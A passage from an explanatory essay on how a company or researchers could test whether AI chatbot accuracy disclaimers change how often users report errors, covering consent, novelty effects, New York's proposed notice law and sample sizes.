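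Removing the footer carries some risk, although the evidence that general footers protect people is weak. The company could keep the warning on the sign-up screen for everyone, leave medical and legal questions out of the test, and stop the test if users without the footer suffered more harm. If reviewers find a dangerous answer, the company should correct it and tell the user at once. The analysis would then count only error reports that arrived before the correction.

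Asking for consent could affect the result, because someone who knows that the test is about error warnings may start looking for errors. OpenAI's study of emotional use states that users should be told about experiments on emotional well-being and opt in to them. A test of a line about train times is less sensitive, but the company could still ask people to join a study of "changes to the text on the screen" and explain the purpose later. Those who join may be more eager to give feedback than other users, which would make r look too high in every group.

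A new notice may also attract attention for only a few days, while people who have seen a footer for a year will not forget its message as soon as the company removes it. The company should therefore analyse new accounts separately, assign them to a test group before their first answer, and follow them for several months. Even new users will have seen warnings on other chatbots, so the experiment can measure the effect of one product's notice, but not of everything people have heard about AI mistakes.

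### When a company or a law changes the notice

A product change made for reasons other than research can serve as a natural experiment if it reaches some users before others. For example, a company might add a footer to its phone app in March and to its website in June. Researchers could compare how the rate of valid reports per error changed on each platform between March and June. If the rate fell from 5% to 4% on the app and from 5% to 4.8% on the website, the estimated effect of the footer would be a fall of 0.8 percentage points. This estimate assumes that both rates would have followed the same trend without the footer.

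Companies tend to change notices and models together, which often makes it unreliable to compare complaints before and after a notice changes. Medical disclaimers, for example, became rarer as more accurate models appeared, so a change in complaints over those years could reflect the missing disclaimers or the better models.

A law requiring disclaimers could allow a cleaner before-and-after comparison. The New York State Senate's *S. 934--A* would require operators of generative AI systems to display a clear and conspicuous notice that outputs may be inaccurate. The state legislature passed the assembly's version on 9 March 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026). The bill was still awaiting the governor's decision at the end of July, according to EP's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Transparency Bill* (2026), and would take effect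 90 days after signing.

If the bill became law, researchers could compare users in New York with users in neighbouring states. The comparison would work only for products that had no notice before the law and then added one just in New York. Most major chatbots already have a notice, and other companies may find it simpler to add one nationwide. Publicity about the law could also make people in both places think more about AI errors.

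The same law would make the live experiment harder to run. According to BillTrack50, the penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, and each user who does not receive the notice counts as a separate violation. A company that withheld the notice from 100,000 New Yorkers could face a penalty of up to $100 million. To avoid the penalty, a company would have to keep New Yorkers out of the no-notice group, or show all of them a notice and vary only its wording.

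### Results that would support each answer

The table shows what each of the three answers predicts about the difference between users who see only the disclaimer and users who see nothing.

| Answer | Valid reports per error | n | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers suppress reports | Lower | Same or slightly lower | Lower |
| Disclaimers change little | Same | Same | Same |
| Disclaimers can raise reports | Higher | Higher | Same |

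If n rose and r fell, extra checking and suppression would both be occurring, and the break-even condition would show which affected reports more.

Showing that disclaimers change little would take more data than detecting a large effect. Suppose users reported 5% of errors in both groups, with 6,700 errors in each. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.74 percentage points either way, so the disclaimer could have cut reports by as much as 15% in relative terms. To rule out a relative fall of more than 5%, the company would need about 58,000 errors per group.
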